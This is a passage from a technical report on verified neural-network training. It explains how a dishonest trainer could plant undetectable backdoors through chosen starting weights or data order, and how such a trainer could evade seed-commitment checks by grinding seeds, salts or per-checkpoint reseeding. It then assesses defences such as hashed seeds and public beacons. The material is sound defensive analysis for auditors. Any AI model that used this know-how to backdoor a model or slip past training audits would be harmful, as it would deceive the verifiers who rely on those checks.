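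For deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result, which holds however much computing power the verifier has. For any test that labels a matrix "planted" or "honest", the probability that it labels a planted matrix "planted" exceeds the probability that it labels an honest matrix "planted" by at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. The test is therefore nearly useless when m is much smaller than n.

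They also give a simple test that comes close to this limit. Planting a key slightly shortens each row of the matrix, which lowers the sum of the squared entries by about m on average. In an honest matrix, this sum averages mn and has a standard deviation of √(2mn). With a million inputs and m = 1,000, the sum averages a billion and the standard deviation is about 45,000, but the planted key lowers the sum by only about 1,000. The test would flag a planted matrix about one percentage point more often than an honest one. A verifier would need thousands of such matrices from the same trainer to tell with confidence whether the trainer was planting keys.

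An honestly drawn random matrix of this kind normally has such a key too, in the form of at least one list of +1s and −1s that its first layer almost cancels, but finding the list is infeasible. A trainer who plants a key chooses the list first and then draws a matrix to fit it. The result is almost as typical as any other random matrix, but this trainer knows the list. Inspecting the weights can't reveal that knowledge, so the verifier needs evidence of how the weights were chosen.

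Statistical checks have also failed in a related field, where a company uses the record of a training run to prove that it owns a model. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, forged records that passed a check based on statistics of the saved models. They also report that other researchers forged records that passed a check based on retraining.

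Requiring the starting weights to be the output of a standard pseudorandom generator removes most of the trainer's freedom, because the trainer can then plant a key only by finding a seed that expands into a suitable matrix. For a key chosen in advance, each seed works with probability roughly 2^−n, so the search is infeasible even for a small image of 784 pixels. The trainer also can't take the matrix from some seed and look for its key, because that problem is as infeasible for the trainer as for everyone else.

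### Remedies that establish where the numbers came from

Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to keep the trainer from tampering with the random numbers in verified training. The verifier can supply them as part of the input, the trainer can prove that it sampled them correctly, or a group of servers can produce them jointly with a coin-flipping protocol, which works if at least one server is honest.

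A proof of correct sampling has to show how the trainer got the numbers, for example that a fixed rule computed them from a value outside the trainer's control. Checking the numbers alone is not enough, because fair coin flips can produce any sequence.

Goldwasser and colleagues see two drawbacks to these remedies. Proving that the training was done correctly takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. More seriously, the remedies fit a company that only supplies computing power for an algorithm the client has specified. A company that also contributes its expertise is considerably harder to control, and the researchers leave that case for future work.

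The user of a model can try to disarm a backdoor without detecting it, by running the model on several copies of each input with random noise added and averaging the outputs. This makes small changes to the input ineffective, but a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

### Why the order of the data changes the result

The data order is the trainer's other large set of random choices. Training on the same examples in a different order gives a different model because each minibatch updates weights that earlier minibatches have already changed.

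Let w₀ be the starting weights and η the step size. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two minibatches at w₀, that is, the directions in which their errors grow fastest. The first update moves the weights to w₀ − ηg₁. At this new point the second minibatch has a slightly different gradient, approximately g₂ − ηH₂g₁, where the matrix H₂ describes how that gradient changes as the weights change. After both updates, the weights are approximately

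w₂ ≈ w₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁.

Swapping the two minibatches leaves the middle term unchanged but turns the last term into η²H₁g₂. For a pass with N minibatches, the corresponding term is η² times the sum of H_j·g_k over all pairs in which minibatch k comes before minibatch j.

In the parcel example, the formula is exact. The step size is 1/2, the gradient of a minibatch with average delay m is w − m, and H is 1. With w₀ = 0, the terms that don't depend on order add up to 4 however the trainer divides the parcels. The last term is −m₁/4. If the first minibatch contains the short delays, which average 1, the final weight is 3.75. If it contains the long delays, which average 7, the final weight is 2.25.

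Random orders push the weights in varying directions, and these effects partly cancel. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) compares this to a random walk, whose distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the trainer chooses an order that makes all the effects point the same way, their total grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 updates, the total would be 10,000 times one update's effect instead of about 100 times.

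### The ordering attacks of 2021

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an attacker can damage a model by choosing the order of its training data. The attacker controls the software that delivers the data but does not alter any example. During the first pass through the data, the attacker leaves the order alone and trains a small model of its own on the same examples. After that, it ranks the examples by how badly the small model predicts them and delivers them in a harmful order, such as from easiest to hardest.

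They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and on AG News, a collection of news texts. The ranges cover four ways of using the ranking.

| Data order | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AG News accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Same minibatches, chosen order | 78.2–79.7% | 51.5–54.0% | 90.4–91.8% |
| Examples regrouped into new minibatches | 26.1–31.0% | 18.0–31.4% | 56.5–89.2% |

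The figures in the last row understate the harm because they come from each model's best pass, which was the first, before the attack started. In almost all later passes, the image models did little better than guessing.

Regrouping examples does much more harm than reordering minibatches because it makes the minibatches differ from one another. A random minibatch mixes easy and hard examples, so its gradient is close to the average and its position in the order matters little. Sorting the examples by difficulty produces minibatches that are all easy or all hard, and their gradients move the weights in different directions.

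The moderate losses in the middle row depended on reusing the same minibatches throughout the run. When Shumailov and colleagues drew new minibatches for each pass and let the attacker choose only their order, CIFAR-10 accuracy was between 89.4% and 90.3%, almost as high as without an attack. Drawing new minibatches also meant randomly cropping and rotating the photographs again, so part of the earlier loss may have come from repeating identical images. In either case, fresh random minibatches are a good defence against an attacker who can only reorder them, but they would not stop a trainer who decides what goes into each one.

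A trainer who picks the random numbers can use them to plant a backdoor. This is usually more useful to the trainer than ruining the model, unless it wants a competitor's method to look bad in a comparison. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor without altering any training images. They first calculated how the weights would change if the network trained on images with a certain pattern, the trigger, and a false label. They then drew 300 random minibatches of unaltered images and used the one that changed the weights in the most similar way. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such minibatches.

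After the attack, the network assigned 91% of test images with a flag-like trigger, which affected 30% of the image, to the attacker's chosen class. This attack required access to the network during training, which a trainer always has. Without that access, the rate was 68%. Training on images that contained the trigger gave a rate of more than 99%, while ordinary training gave about 10%, as expected by chance with ten classes. Accuracy on normal images was 78.5% after the attack with access and 79.6% without any attack.

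Results varied widely with the chosen class, and the 91% figure had a standard deviation of 13 points. A second trigger, made of white lines, worked much less well, reaching 34% at best with access to the network and 18% without.

This backdoor attack may use some images several times and leave others out, so it does more than reorder the data. The protocol of Garg and colleagues requires the same examples in every pass, so it would reject the attack in this form. When the minibatches are hidden, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* allows a protocol to check only that every example belongs to the committed data, and such a protocol would accept the attack.

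A trainer might also be able to fit the attack into a valid reordering. Five minibatches of 32 images use only 160 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the trainer could put them at the end of the last pass, where no later updates would undo their effect. The backdoor results of Shumailov and colleagues do not show how well this would work.

### Later experiments with order

Li and colleagues tried an attack in which the trainer had much less control. They chose 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits to put first, one at a time. At each position, they tried every remaining digit from a pool of 5,000 and kept the one that most reduced the sum of the weights in one layer, which tends to switch off ReLU units. After five passes, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% in the usual order. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs, because they ran each version only once and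 placing 50 chosen digits first did less harm than placing 20.

LeDoux found a far larger effect in the opposite direction. The task was arithmetic modulo 9,973, and the networks trained on 0.3% of the possible inputs. With a new shuffle for each pass, test accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. With two fixed orders of the same examples, repeated in every pass, it reached 99.5%, after 487 passes for one order and 659 for the other. One of these orders was a random shuffle that LeDoux drew once and kept. Another fixed order, which LeDoux constructed, prevented the network from learning at all.

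Modular arithmetic has a regular structure that the order of examples can reinforce, so the effect on photographs or ordinary text may be much smaller. The experiment still shows that a verifier who requires a random order must also specify whether the trainer shuffles once or before every pass. LeDoux points out that an audit of the data would find nothing wrong, because every example is legitimate and the dataset's contents are unchanged.

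A trainer may have honest reasons for choosing the order of the training data. LeDoux cites GraB, a method by Lu and colleagues that uses gradients from earlier passes to arrange the next one and speeds up training on image and language tasks. A verifier could permit such a method if the trainer proves that it followed the rule, because the run then determines the order and the trainer cannot choose it freely.

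### Free choice compared with grinding

A trainer who can choose among 2^k possibilities has k bits of freedom. Choosing one of a thousand seeds gives the trainer about 10 bits. Choosing the order of a million examples gives about 18.5 million bits, the base-2 logarithm of the 1,000,000! possible orders.

| What the trainer chooses | Bits of choice |
|---|---|
| One of a thousand seeds | 10 |
| One of a trillion seeds | 40 |
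| The first 100 of 60,000 examples, in order | 1,587 |
| The contents and order of 10,000 minibatches of 100 examples | 13.2 million |
| The complete order of a million examples | 18.5 million |

A trainer who only wants a certain feature in the data order could plausibly try a trillion seeds, because they can check each seed by expanding it, without training a model. But a trillion seeds are only just enough to choose which two of a million examples come last, and in what order, since there are about a trillion ordered pairs.

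The number of bits limits what the trainer can achieve. The grinding limit of Np still applies, where N is the number of options, but if the trainer can choose the order freely, N is so large that the limit rules out almost nothing.

Most of the 18.5 million bits are of no use to a trainer who cannot work out which orders are good. Free choice is powerful because the trainer can build an order step by step. Li and colleagues needed only about 495,000 short trials to choose their 100 examples, because they could keep each good choice while looking for the next. A trainer redrawing seeds would need about 2^1,587 attempts to get the same sequence, because each new seed changes every position at once. The advantage of free choice is even clearer for the planted starting weights, which the trainer computes directly, without any trials.

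A rule that derives every random number from one seed limits the trainer to grinding (trying many seeds and keeping the one it prefers), provided that the trainer cannot rearrange the dataset after learning the seed. The verifier must also specify the generator, because a trainer that writes its own program for expanding the seed can put the numbers it wants into the program.

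## Can the seed be computed from the committed data?

A trainer has to settle on its data before training anyway, and a hash of the data looks like a random number. If a rule makes this hash the seed, the trainer no longer picks a seed, and nobody else has to supply one.

Computing the seed from the committed data is different from recording a seed that the trainer chose. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes that the trainer put its seeds, its starting weights and the hashes of its training examples into a hash tree. A hash tree hashes items in groups (often pairs), then hashes the results in the same way until a single value, the root, is left. Changing any item changes the root, so the trainer can't alter the record after signing the root, but it can choose the seed freely before signing. If the trainer instead computes the seed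 from the data, the seed is an output of the hash rather than an input.

### Hashing the hashes of the examples

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a trainer that gives its dataset, its settings and a series of checkpoints to a verifier who will keep them secret. The trainer may have used forbidden data and now claim to have used a harmless dataset. If it controls the random choices, it can easily fake the record. It can pass off weights close to the finished model's as the random starting weights, or invent examples whose gradients pull the weights towards the model it already has.

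Their remedy is to compute the seed s from the examples d₁ to d_a:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand).

H is a public hash function, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The last item, s_rand, is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. Choi and colleagues include it so that the trainer can run several experiments on the same data. Two public pseudorandom generators then expand s, one into the starting weights and the other into a permutation of the dataset. The trainer uses the examples in the permuted order and can hold out the last ones for testing, so it doesn't choose the test examples by hand either.

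Inventing data afterwards is now circular. To make an example that moves the weights in a chosen direction, the trainer must know the weights when training reaches that example, but those weights depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the example. If the trainer changes a single bit of one example, it gets unrelated starting weights and an unrelated order, for which the example was not designed. Choi and colleagues mention that an example that moves the weights in the chosen direction whatever their values might avoid this problem, but they know of no method for making one.

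The verifier hashes the dataset, recomputes the seed s and compares the starting weights. Checking the order of the training examples is harder, since repeating the whole run would take too much compute. Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model predicts an example unusually well just after training on it. For each segment of the run between two checkpoints, the verifier samples some of the examples assigned to that segment and measures how much the model's predictions of them improved. If the stated order is false, each sampled example has a 50% chance of improving more than the median example in the dataset. With 100 sampled examples, 65 or more would then exceed the median only about 0.2% of the time. This test and their other new checks together use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any segments the verifier retrains.

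This test shows which segment an example belongs to but not its position within the segment. In the main experiment, which trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 language model for 18,000 updates, each segment was 1,000 updates long. A trainer who rearranged examples within the last segment would pass the test, and the verifier would have to retrain that segment to have a chance of noticing.

The protection also depends on the kind of model. Choi and colleagues point out that a linear model ends up near the same solution from any starting weights, so its trainer can alter the dataset slightly, accept whatever seed results, and still get almost the model it wanted. They argue informally that this should fail for neural networks. Rearranging the b units of a hidden layer, along with their connections, gives a network that computes the same function with its weights in different places. There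 are b! such arrangements, or about 10^158 when b = 100, and a random start is equally likely to lead to any of them. A run from new starting weights would therefore almost never end near one particular set of final weights. The argument assumes that the arrangements lie far apart, which they have not proved.

### Sorting the commitments

A trainer who wants to keep its data secret can hash commitments instead of examples. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, do this in a system called ZkAudit, which produces zero-knowledge proofs of training for image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The trainer

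1. commits to each training example separately,
2. sorts the commitments as a dictionary sorts words and publishes the list,
3. computes the data order from random bits that it cannot choose,
4. proves every update in that order and publishes a commitment to the final weights.

In the main version, the random bits come from a public beacon. An appendix describes how to do without one. The trainer builds a hash tree over the sorted commitments and uses the root as the random bits. If it needs more, it hashes the root again and again:

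r₀ = root(sorted c₁, …, c_n), r₁ = H(r₀), r₂ = H(r₁), and so on.

Choi and colleagues assume in their formula that the dataset already has an initial order, so a trainer can get a different seed from the same data by swapping two examples. A million examples can be ordered in 1,000,000! ways, and none looks more suspicious than another. Requiring the trainer to sort removes this choice, because a given set of commitments then has only one possible list and one root.

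The ZkAudit rule covers only the data order. Training starts either from random weights or from a public pretrained model, and the protocol includes no method for deriving random starting weights from the root. Extending the rule to random weights would be simple, since the root can supply as many bits as needed. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that the rule prevents attacks on the data order but not attacks through the content of the data.

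### The Fiat–Shamir method and what it costs

Both schemes use the Fiat–Shamir method from cryptography. In many proofs, the prover first commits to something, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover has to answer it. The commitment comes first because a prover who knew the challenge in advance could choose a commitment to suit it. The Fiat–Shamir method removes the live verifier by having the prover compute the challenge as a hash of the commitment. If the hash function behaves like a random oracle, the prover still cannot know the challenge before fixing the commitment. In the training schemes, the data serve as the commitment and the seed as the challenge.

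A well-known weakness of the method is that a prover with a hash function can privately try one commitment after another until it gets a challenge that lets it cheat. A live verifier sends one challenge and would notice a prover who kept starting again. If a fraction ε of all challenges would let the prover cheat, Q attempts give it a chance of at most Qε, for the same reason that N training runs give a trainer a chance of at most Np.

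Designers of proofs deal with this by making ε very small, usually by adding more challenges. If ε is 2^−128, the probability that any of 2^80 attempts succeeds is at most 2^−48. This does not work for training, because the share of seeds that lead to a model refusing a certain loan depends on the data and the learning algorithm. If that share is one in a thousand, a longer hash or a stronger proof will not reduce it.

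### What the trainer can still vary

The trainer's power therefore depends on how many acceptable hash inputs it can produce. The table gives examples. The photographs are from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each.

| What the trainer varies | Seeds it can get this way | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The 32-bit number in the formula of Choi and colleagues | 4.3 billion | Fixing the number or allowing only a few values |
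| The order in which a million examples are listed | 1,000,000! | Sorting |
| A 128-bit salt in the commitment to one example | 2^128 | Leaving out the salts |
| One colour value in one photograph, by one step | About 300 million | A dataset that someone else has fixed |
| Which two of a million examples to leave out | 500 billion | A dataset that someone else has fixed |

A trainer who collects its own data can always find an edit that makes no difference to the model, such as an extra space at the end of a text. The verifier may see the edited example and still have no reason to object.

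Tan and colleagues raise the problem of salts. If the seed is a hash of the commitment, they argue, the trainer can redraw the randomness inside the commitment until it gets a seed it likes. ZkAudit is open to this, because it requires commitments that hide the data, and such commitments need salts to stop outsiders from testing guesses. (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues mention a salt explicitly only for the weights.)

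The trainer could instead hash the data directly, without salts, and keep the seed secret. It would then have to prove in zero knowledge that the seed matches the committed data, which Tan and colleagues say adds significant overhead. The proof has to reproduce every step of the hash function. A standard circuit for SHA-256, a common hash function, has more than 20,000 AND gates for each 64 bytes of input, so hashing the CIFAR-10 training images would take over 50 billion gates. Hash functions designed for use in proofs, such as Poseidon, add much less overhead. Choi and colleagues avoid this overhead because their verifier sees the data or at least the hashes. But no way of hashing the data resolves the issues in the last two rows of the table.

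The formula of Choi and colleagues does not include settings such as the number of updates, so a trainer can look at the seed first and then adjust those settings. Adding them to the hash would prevent that, but it would also give the trainer another input to vary.

The hash works best when the trainer has no influence on the data. If a regulator prescribes a public dataset in sorted order, without salts, and fixes all the settings, only one seed is possible. The regulator might also allow a run number from 0 to 9 as an input, so that an honest trainer can replace a failed run. A dishonest trainer could then choose among ten seeds. If an outcome has probability p for each seed, the trainer can get it with probability at most 10p, regardless of computing power.

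### Searching through seeds without training

How much the trainer gains from billions of seeds depends on whether it can judge a seed without training a model. It can if it only cares about the data order. Suppose the trainer wants three particular examples out of a million to be among the last 1,000, where no later updates will weaken their effect much. A random order has this property with probability

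(1,000 × 999 × 998) / (1,000,000 × 999,999 × 999,998) ≈ 10^−9.

The 32-bit number alone gives 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) seeds. On average, about four of them produce such an order, and the chance that at least one does is almost 99%.

The search takes little computation. The 32-bit number comes last in the formula, and ordinary hash functions read their input in order, so the trainer can process the million example hashes once and redo only the final step for each number. If the permutation generator fills the last places first, the trainer needs only 1,000 random numbers per seed to see which examples end up there. At 100 million random numbers per second, a single processor core could try every seed in about 12 hours. If the generator fills the last places last, the search takes about 12,000 core-hours, still little compared with training a large model.

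Sorting the commitments, as in ZkAudit, doesn't prevent the search. A new salt usually moves a commitment to another place in the list and shifts its neighbours, so the trainer has to recompute much of the hash tree. But the trainer can pick 32 examples and find a second salt for each that keeps its commitment between the same two neighbours, which takes roughly half a million tries per example. Choosing between the two salts for each example gives 2^32 different roots, and switching one salt requires recomputing only about 20 hashes.

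Each further example that the trainer wants among the last 1,000 makes the search a thousand times longer. To place k given examples in the last fraction f of the order, the trainer must try about 1/f^k seeds. Three examples take a billion seeds, and ten would take 10^30, which is too many to try. An attack that needs a hundred particular examples in particular places is therefore infeasible under either scheme, although a trainer who writes the order by hand can do it easily.

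Some attacks work with a less specific order. The backdoor of Shumailov and colleagues usually needed only three to five minibatches, each the best of 300 random ones. The last three minibatches of a random order are all that good with a probability of about 1/300³, or one in 27 million, so about 160 of the 2^32 possible seeds would give such an order. Finding five such minibatches would take about 2.4 trillion seeds, which is more than a 32-bit number provides, but salts or edits can provide enough.

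To recognise a good order without training, the trainer would have to estimate each minibatch's effect on a substitute model, an approach that made the backdoor less reliable. Shumailov and colleagues did not search through seeds, so the figure of 160 is only an estimate of what such a search might find.

Searching for a property of the finished model takes more compute, because each attempt requires a training run. A trainer with enough compute for a thousand runs can change the 32-bit number a thousand times and gain as much as it would by choosing the seeds itself, so computing the seed from the data doesn't reduce this kind of grinding.

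The two kinds of search can also be combined. Suppose some feature of the data order, such as the make-up of the last minibatches, has a correlation of 0.5 with the final score. The best of 2^32 seeds would lie about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean on that feature. Training once with that seed would raise the score by an average of 3.2 standard deviations, as much as choosing the best of a thousand full runs. A trainer might look for such a feature in the last minibatches, since the most recent minibatches mattered most in the fairness results of Ganesh and colleagues. The actual strength of these correlations would have to be measured.

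### One seed for the run or a new one at each checkpoint

Another possible rule is to compute a new seed at every checkpoint from a hash of the commitment to the current weights. This can make grinding far more effective, even though nobody can know the later minibatches when training begins. A trainer who dislikes the latest segment can go back to the checkpoint before it, put a new salt into that commitment, and get a new seed for that segment without changing the rest of the run.

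Proofs with several rounds of challenges have the same problem when a hash function replaces the verifier. The prover can return to an earlier round and ask for a different challenge. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner analysed this in 2016 and called it a state-restoration attack.

A simple model shows how much the trainer gains. Suppose the run has T segments, each of which adds an independent random amount to the final score, and the score has standard deviation σ. Each segment's contribution then has standard deviation σ/√T. Let g(N) be the average position of the best of N attempts, in standard deviations, which is 1.5 for ten attempts. With one seed per run, N runs give a gain of g(N)σ. If the trainer can instead keep the best of N attempts at every segment, the gain is

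T × g(N) × σ/√T = √T × g(N)σ.

Trying N seeds for each segment takes the same compute as trying N seeds for the full run. With 100 segments and ten attempts at each, the trainer gains about 15σ instead of 1.5σ. With a single seed for the whole run, it would need more than 10^48 runs to gain 15σ.

Real training is less convenient for the trainer because the segments' contributions do not simply add up, and the trainer may be unable to tell early on which attempt will turn out best. But for properties that depend mainly on the latest minibatches, the trainer could concentrate its attempts on the end of the run. A thousand attempts at the last of 100 segments would take only as much compute as ten full runs.

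The safer rule is to derive every later seed from the first, for example as s_i = H(s ∘ i) for segment i. A trainer who wants a different last segment then needs a different s and has to start again. ZkAudit does something similar by repeatedly hashing the same root. Hashing the exact weights without a salt would also leave the trainer nothing to vary between segments, but only if the arithmetic is exact. If the verifier tolerates small numerical differences, the trainer can change the last digit of one weight and get a new seed.

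A trainer who receives one dataset after another needs a new seed for each one, because the later data do not exist yet. For this case, Choi and colleagues apply their formula to each dataset separately. A harmless edit to the newest dataset then gives a new seed, and testing it requires training only on that dataset. Choi and colleagues also require each dataset to be large enough that the trainer cannot find a particular order by trial and error. This is easy to satisfy for a complete order, since 35 examples already have more than 2^128 possible orders. But the trainer can still find a seed that puts a few examples in chosen positions, even in a dataset of a million, as the search above shows. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during training.

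### The seeds of the NIST curves

Cryptographers have argued for decades about seeds hashed to show that a choice was random. Much internet encryption uses elliptic curves, which are equations of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Some values of b make the encryption easy to break. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of curves with a seed for each. Anyone could check that b came from a hash of the seed, so nobody could have chosen b directly. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which did not explain them.

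Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015) is a satirical guide to doing this. Its saboteur knows a secret weakness that affects a fraction ε of the curves the public would accept, and hashes seeds until a weak curve comes up. With N curves to choose from, the chance of success is about Nε, as for grinding (*Failures in NIST's ECC standards*, 2016). Bernstein and colleagues ran such searches for harmless properties instead of a real weakness, and showed that it took little computing power to find curves with even very unusual properties.

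Bernstein and colleagues also examined seeds that seem to leave the designer no choice, such as the digits of π or e. Designers use these "nothing up my sleeve" numbers to show that they had no hidden purpose, but they can still choose the constant, the hash function and many details of the procedure. By varying such details plausibly, the researchers could generate millions of curves in the style of one standard, Brainpool, and hundreds of thousands in the style of another, from Microsoft. A saboteur could therefore find a curve with a weakness that affects only one curve in a million. Similarly, a trainer who writes the rule for training seeds can vary the hash function, the file format of the examples and the method for turning a seed into a permutation.

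The best-known story about the NIST seeds was that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke sentence about a pay rise, probably together with a counter. This would not have reassured a sceptic, because whoever generates the seed can keep changing the counter.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had found the real origin of the seeds. They came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that the NSA had started from the computer's clock. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this with his own program. The seed of P-256, for example, is candidate number 1,842 from a generator started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC. No one has explained why the NSA skipped about half of the candidates that met all the known criteria, including number 876 in the P-256 sequence.

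This made it possible to count the seeds the NSA could have tried. Valsorda calculates that the NSA would have had barely 30 bits of choice, even if it could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. In 2017, Bernstein and Lange described the most specific proposal for how the NSA might have planted a weakness. It relied on 70 bits of choice, so the discovery rules it out.

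The question stayed open for 26 years because the published hashes put no limit on the number of attempts. A limit could be established only because the NSA had used a simple generator and a clock. Had it drawn the seeds from a better source of randomness, nobody could have reconstructed them, and the suspicion would have remained. Thirty bits is a small number for a weakness as rare as this one, but it would be enough to find, on average, one data order that places three chosen examples among the last 1,000 of a million.

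## What changes when the seed comes from a public beacon or from the verifier?

A trainer that computes the seed from its own data can privately try as many versions of the data as it likes and keep the one whose seed it prefers. It can't do this if the seed also depends on a value that nobody knows until the data are fixed. That value can come from a random beacon or from the verifier.

### Commit first, then wait for the beacon

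The complete procedure has six steps.

1. The trainer computes one commitment c to the sorted dataset, the training program (including the generator that expands the seed) and all the settings, such as the number of passes.
2. It publishes c, together with the number R of a future beacon round, in a place where outsiders can confirm the date.
3. It waits until the beacon publishes the value b of round R.
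4. It hashes the beacon value and the commitment together to get the seed, r = H(b ∘ c).
5. It trains the model with this seed.
6. It publishes a commitment c_w to the finished weights and proves that they result from the committed data and the seed r.

The proof now establishes a stronger statement than when the trainer holds the seed. If D stands for the data together with the program and settings, the statement is:

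there exist D and salts s₁ and s₂ such that c = Com(D; s₁) and c_w = Com(Train(D, r); s₂), where r = H(b ∘ c).

Training must now use the specific seed that anyone can compute from b and c, whereas before it was enough for some seed to produce the model. A model trained with any other seed fails the check.

Each part of the procedure prevents a particular kind of cheating.

| Mistake in the procedure | What the trainer can then do |
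|---|---|
| The commitment leaves out the data | Learn the seed, then alter or rearrange the examples to suit it |
| The commitment leaves out the program or settings | Learn the seed, then adjust the generator, the step size or the number of passes |
| The trainer names no round in advance | Watch the beacon and use a round it likes |
| The named round is already public | Redraw the salt in c until the seed is a good one |
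| Nobody can confirm the date of the commitment | Write the commitment after round R and backdate it |
| The proof does not check the seed | Train with any seed |

The need to name the beacon round in advance is easy to overlook. Otherwise, the trainer can wait for a round whose seed gives the data order it wants. If the beacon publishes a value every minute and one seed in a thousand produces that order, the wait averages about 17 hours. The trainer can check each seed without a training run by expanding it and looking at the order.

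If the trainer makes none of these mistakes, salts and harmless edits no longer help it, because it cannot tell which version of the data will lead to a good seed. An outcome that one seed in a thousand produces then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring for each commitment the trainer publishes, though a trainer who publishes several commitments still gets several seeds.

The seed could also be b alone, but including c gives some protection if the trainer has secretly learned b in advance. If the seed were b alone, that trainer would know the permutation and could arrange its examples so that the ones it wants last come last. Including c in the hash means that every rearrangement changes the seed, so the trainer can only try one arrangement after another.

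### Beacons run by one organisation or by several

NIST runs a beacon that publishes 512 random bits every minute. Each value carries a signature and a link to the previous one, so anyone can check that NIST has not changed an old value. These checks do not rule out that someone knew the value beforehand. *SoK*, a survey of beacon designs by Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, describes how a dishonest operator could produce the values by encrypting a counter with a secret key. The output would look random to everyone else, but the operator could compute every future value.

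For verified training, this kind of leak is as harmful as a biased beacon. A trainer who knows b before publishing its commitment can privately redraw the salt billions of times, just as it can when the seed depends only on the data. Anyone who distrusted the elliptic curves because they came through NIST would have a similar reason to distrust NIST's beacon.

Beacon values are also public. *NIST Randomness Beacon*, a 2013 post on a cryptography mailing list, quotes NIST's warning against using them as secret keys. A seed made from b and c is just as public, which matters if the trainer wants to hide the random numbers.

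The drand beacon, which is unrelated to the drand48 generator, divides trust among several organisations. Each member holds a share of a signing key. In every round, the members sign the round number with their shares, and any group above a set size can combine its partial signatures into one full signature. The hash of that signature is the random value. The full signature is the same whichever members contribute, so members who refuse to sign cannot change it, though enough refusals can stop the beacon.

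The remaining danger is that a group large enough to sign could secretly compute all future values at once. Choi, Manoj and Bonneau note that beacons that derive their values from a fixed key, without adding new randomness, have no way to recover from such a compromise.

A cautious verifier can require values from both beacons, with r = H(b₁ ∘ b₂ ∘ c). The NIST round should come shortly before the drand round, so that a dishonest NIST could not adapt its value to drand's. The members of drand cannot choose their value. The trainer would need help from both beacons to learn the seed early.

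Researchers have also built a beacon that uses quantum measurements. According to *There's no cheating this random number generator* in Science News, Kavuri and colleagues divided the work among institutions and linked the records with hashes, so that users need not trust any single institution.

The seed could also be a hash of events that nobody controls, such as stock price movements. The slide deck *Public randomness, blockchains* estimates that a stock's price provides 6 to 9 unpredictable bits, so a 128-bit seed would need the prices of roughly 15 to 22 stocks. The slides also note that insiders might influence prices.

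### How far a miner can bias a Bitcoin block

Bitcoin produces unpredictable public values as a by-product. Its ledger, the blockchain, grows by one block about every ten minutes. Computers called miners compete for a reward by hashing slightly different versions of the next block until one hash falls below a target. In *Bitcoin as a source of verifiable public randomness*, Bonneau proposed using these blocks as a beacon that yields 64 unpredictable bits at a time.

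A miner can bias the value by throwing away a valid block that would give an unwelcome result. Pierrot and Wesolowski (2017), in *Malleability of the blockchain's entropy*, calculated how much this helps. Let α be the attacker's share of all mining power and p the probability that a block gives the result the attacker wants. The next valid block is welcome with probability p, whoever finds it. With probability α(1 − p), it is unwelcome but the attacker found it, so the attacker discards it and the contest starts again. The total chance of success P therefore satisfies P = p + α(1 − p)P, which gives

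P = p / (1 − α(1 − p)).

An attacker with a quarter of the mining power can raise its chance of a favorable outcome from 50% to 57%. On average it discards one seventh of a block, which cost about $7,600 in lost rewards at 2017 prices. A quarter was a realistic share, since the four largest mining pools each had between 13% and 27% at the time.

An attacker can do little to make a rare outcome more likely, because the other miners usually find the next block before the attacker gets a second try. When p is very small, P is close to p/(1 − α), so an attacker with a quarter of the mining power raises a one-in-a-thousand chance to only 1.33 in a thousand. A trainer who chooses the 32-bit number in Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's scheme could almost certainly find one that places three chosen examples among the last 1,000 of a million. A miner with a quarter of Bitcoin's power would have a chance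 of about 1.3 in a billion of doing the same.

The attacker also has only minutes to decide whether to discard a block before someone else finds one. In that time it can expand a seed and inspect the data order, or train a very small model, but it can't train a large one.

An attacker can do better with more patient strategies. Pierrot and Wesolowski found that an attacker with a quarter of the mining power could reach about 60% by also trying to replace an unfavorable block after its publication, at an expected cost of $53,000. With a day's head start, it could reach 74%. A verifier should therefore not let the trainer name a Bitcoin block far in advance, and should wait for several more blocks before accepting the value. Six is a common choice because the longest accidental split the researchers found in the chain's history had two branches of only four blocks.

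An earlier analysis by Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder, which Pierrot and Wesolowski summarise, assumed that the attacker could bribe every miner. The attacker is then certain to succeed, but must pay for (1 − p)/p discarded blocks on average, where p is the probability that a block gives the desired outcome. That is one block for a coin flip and 999 blocks, or about $53 million at 2017 prices, for a one-in-a-thousand outcome. Bonneau, Clark and Goldfeder considered Bitcoin secure enough for practical use. Pierrot and Wesolowski disagreed, because a partial bias is much cheaper than certainty. For training seeds, a partial bias matters mainly when the trainer wants something that many seeds produce anyway.

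### Ethereum and the last participant

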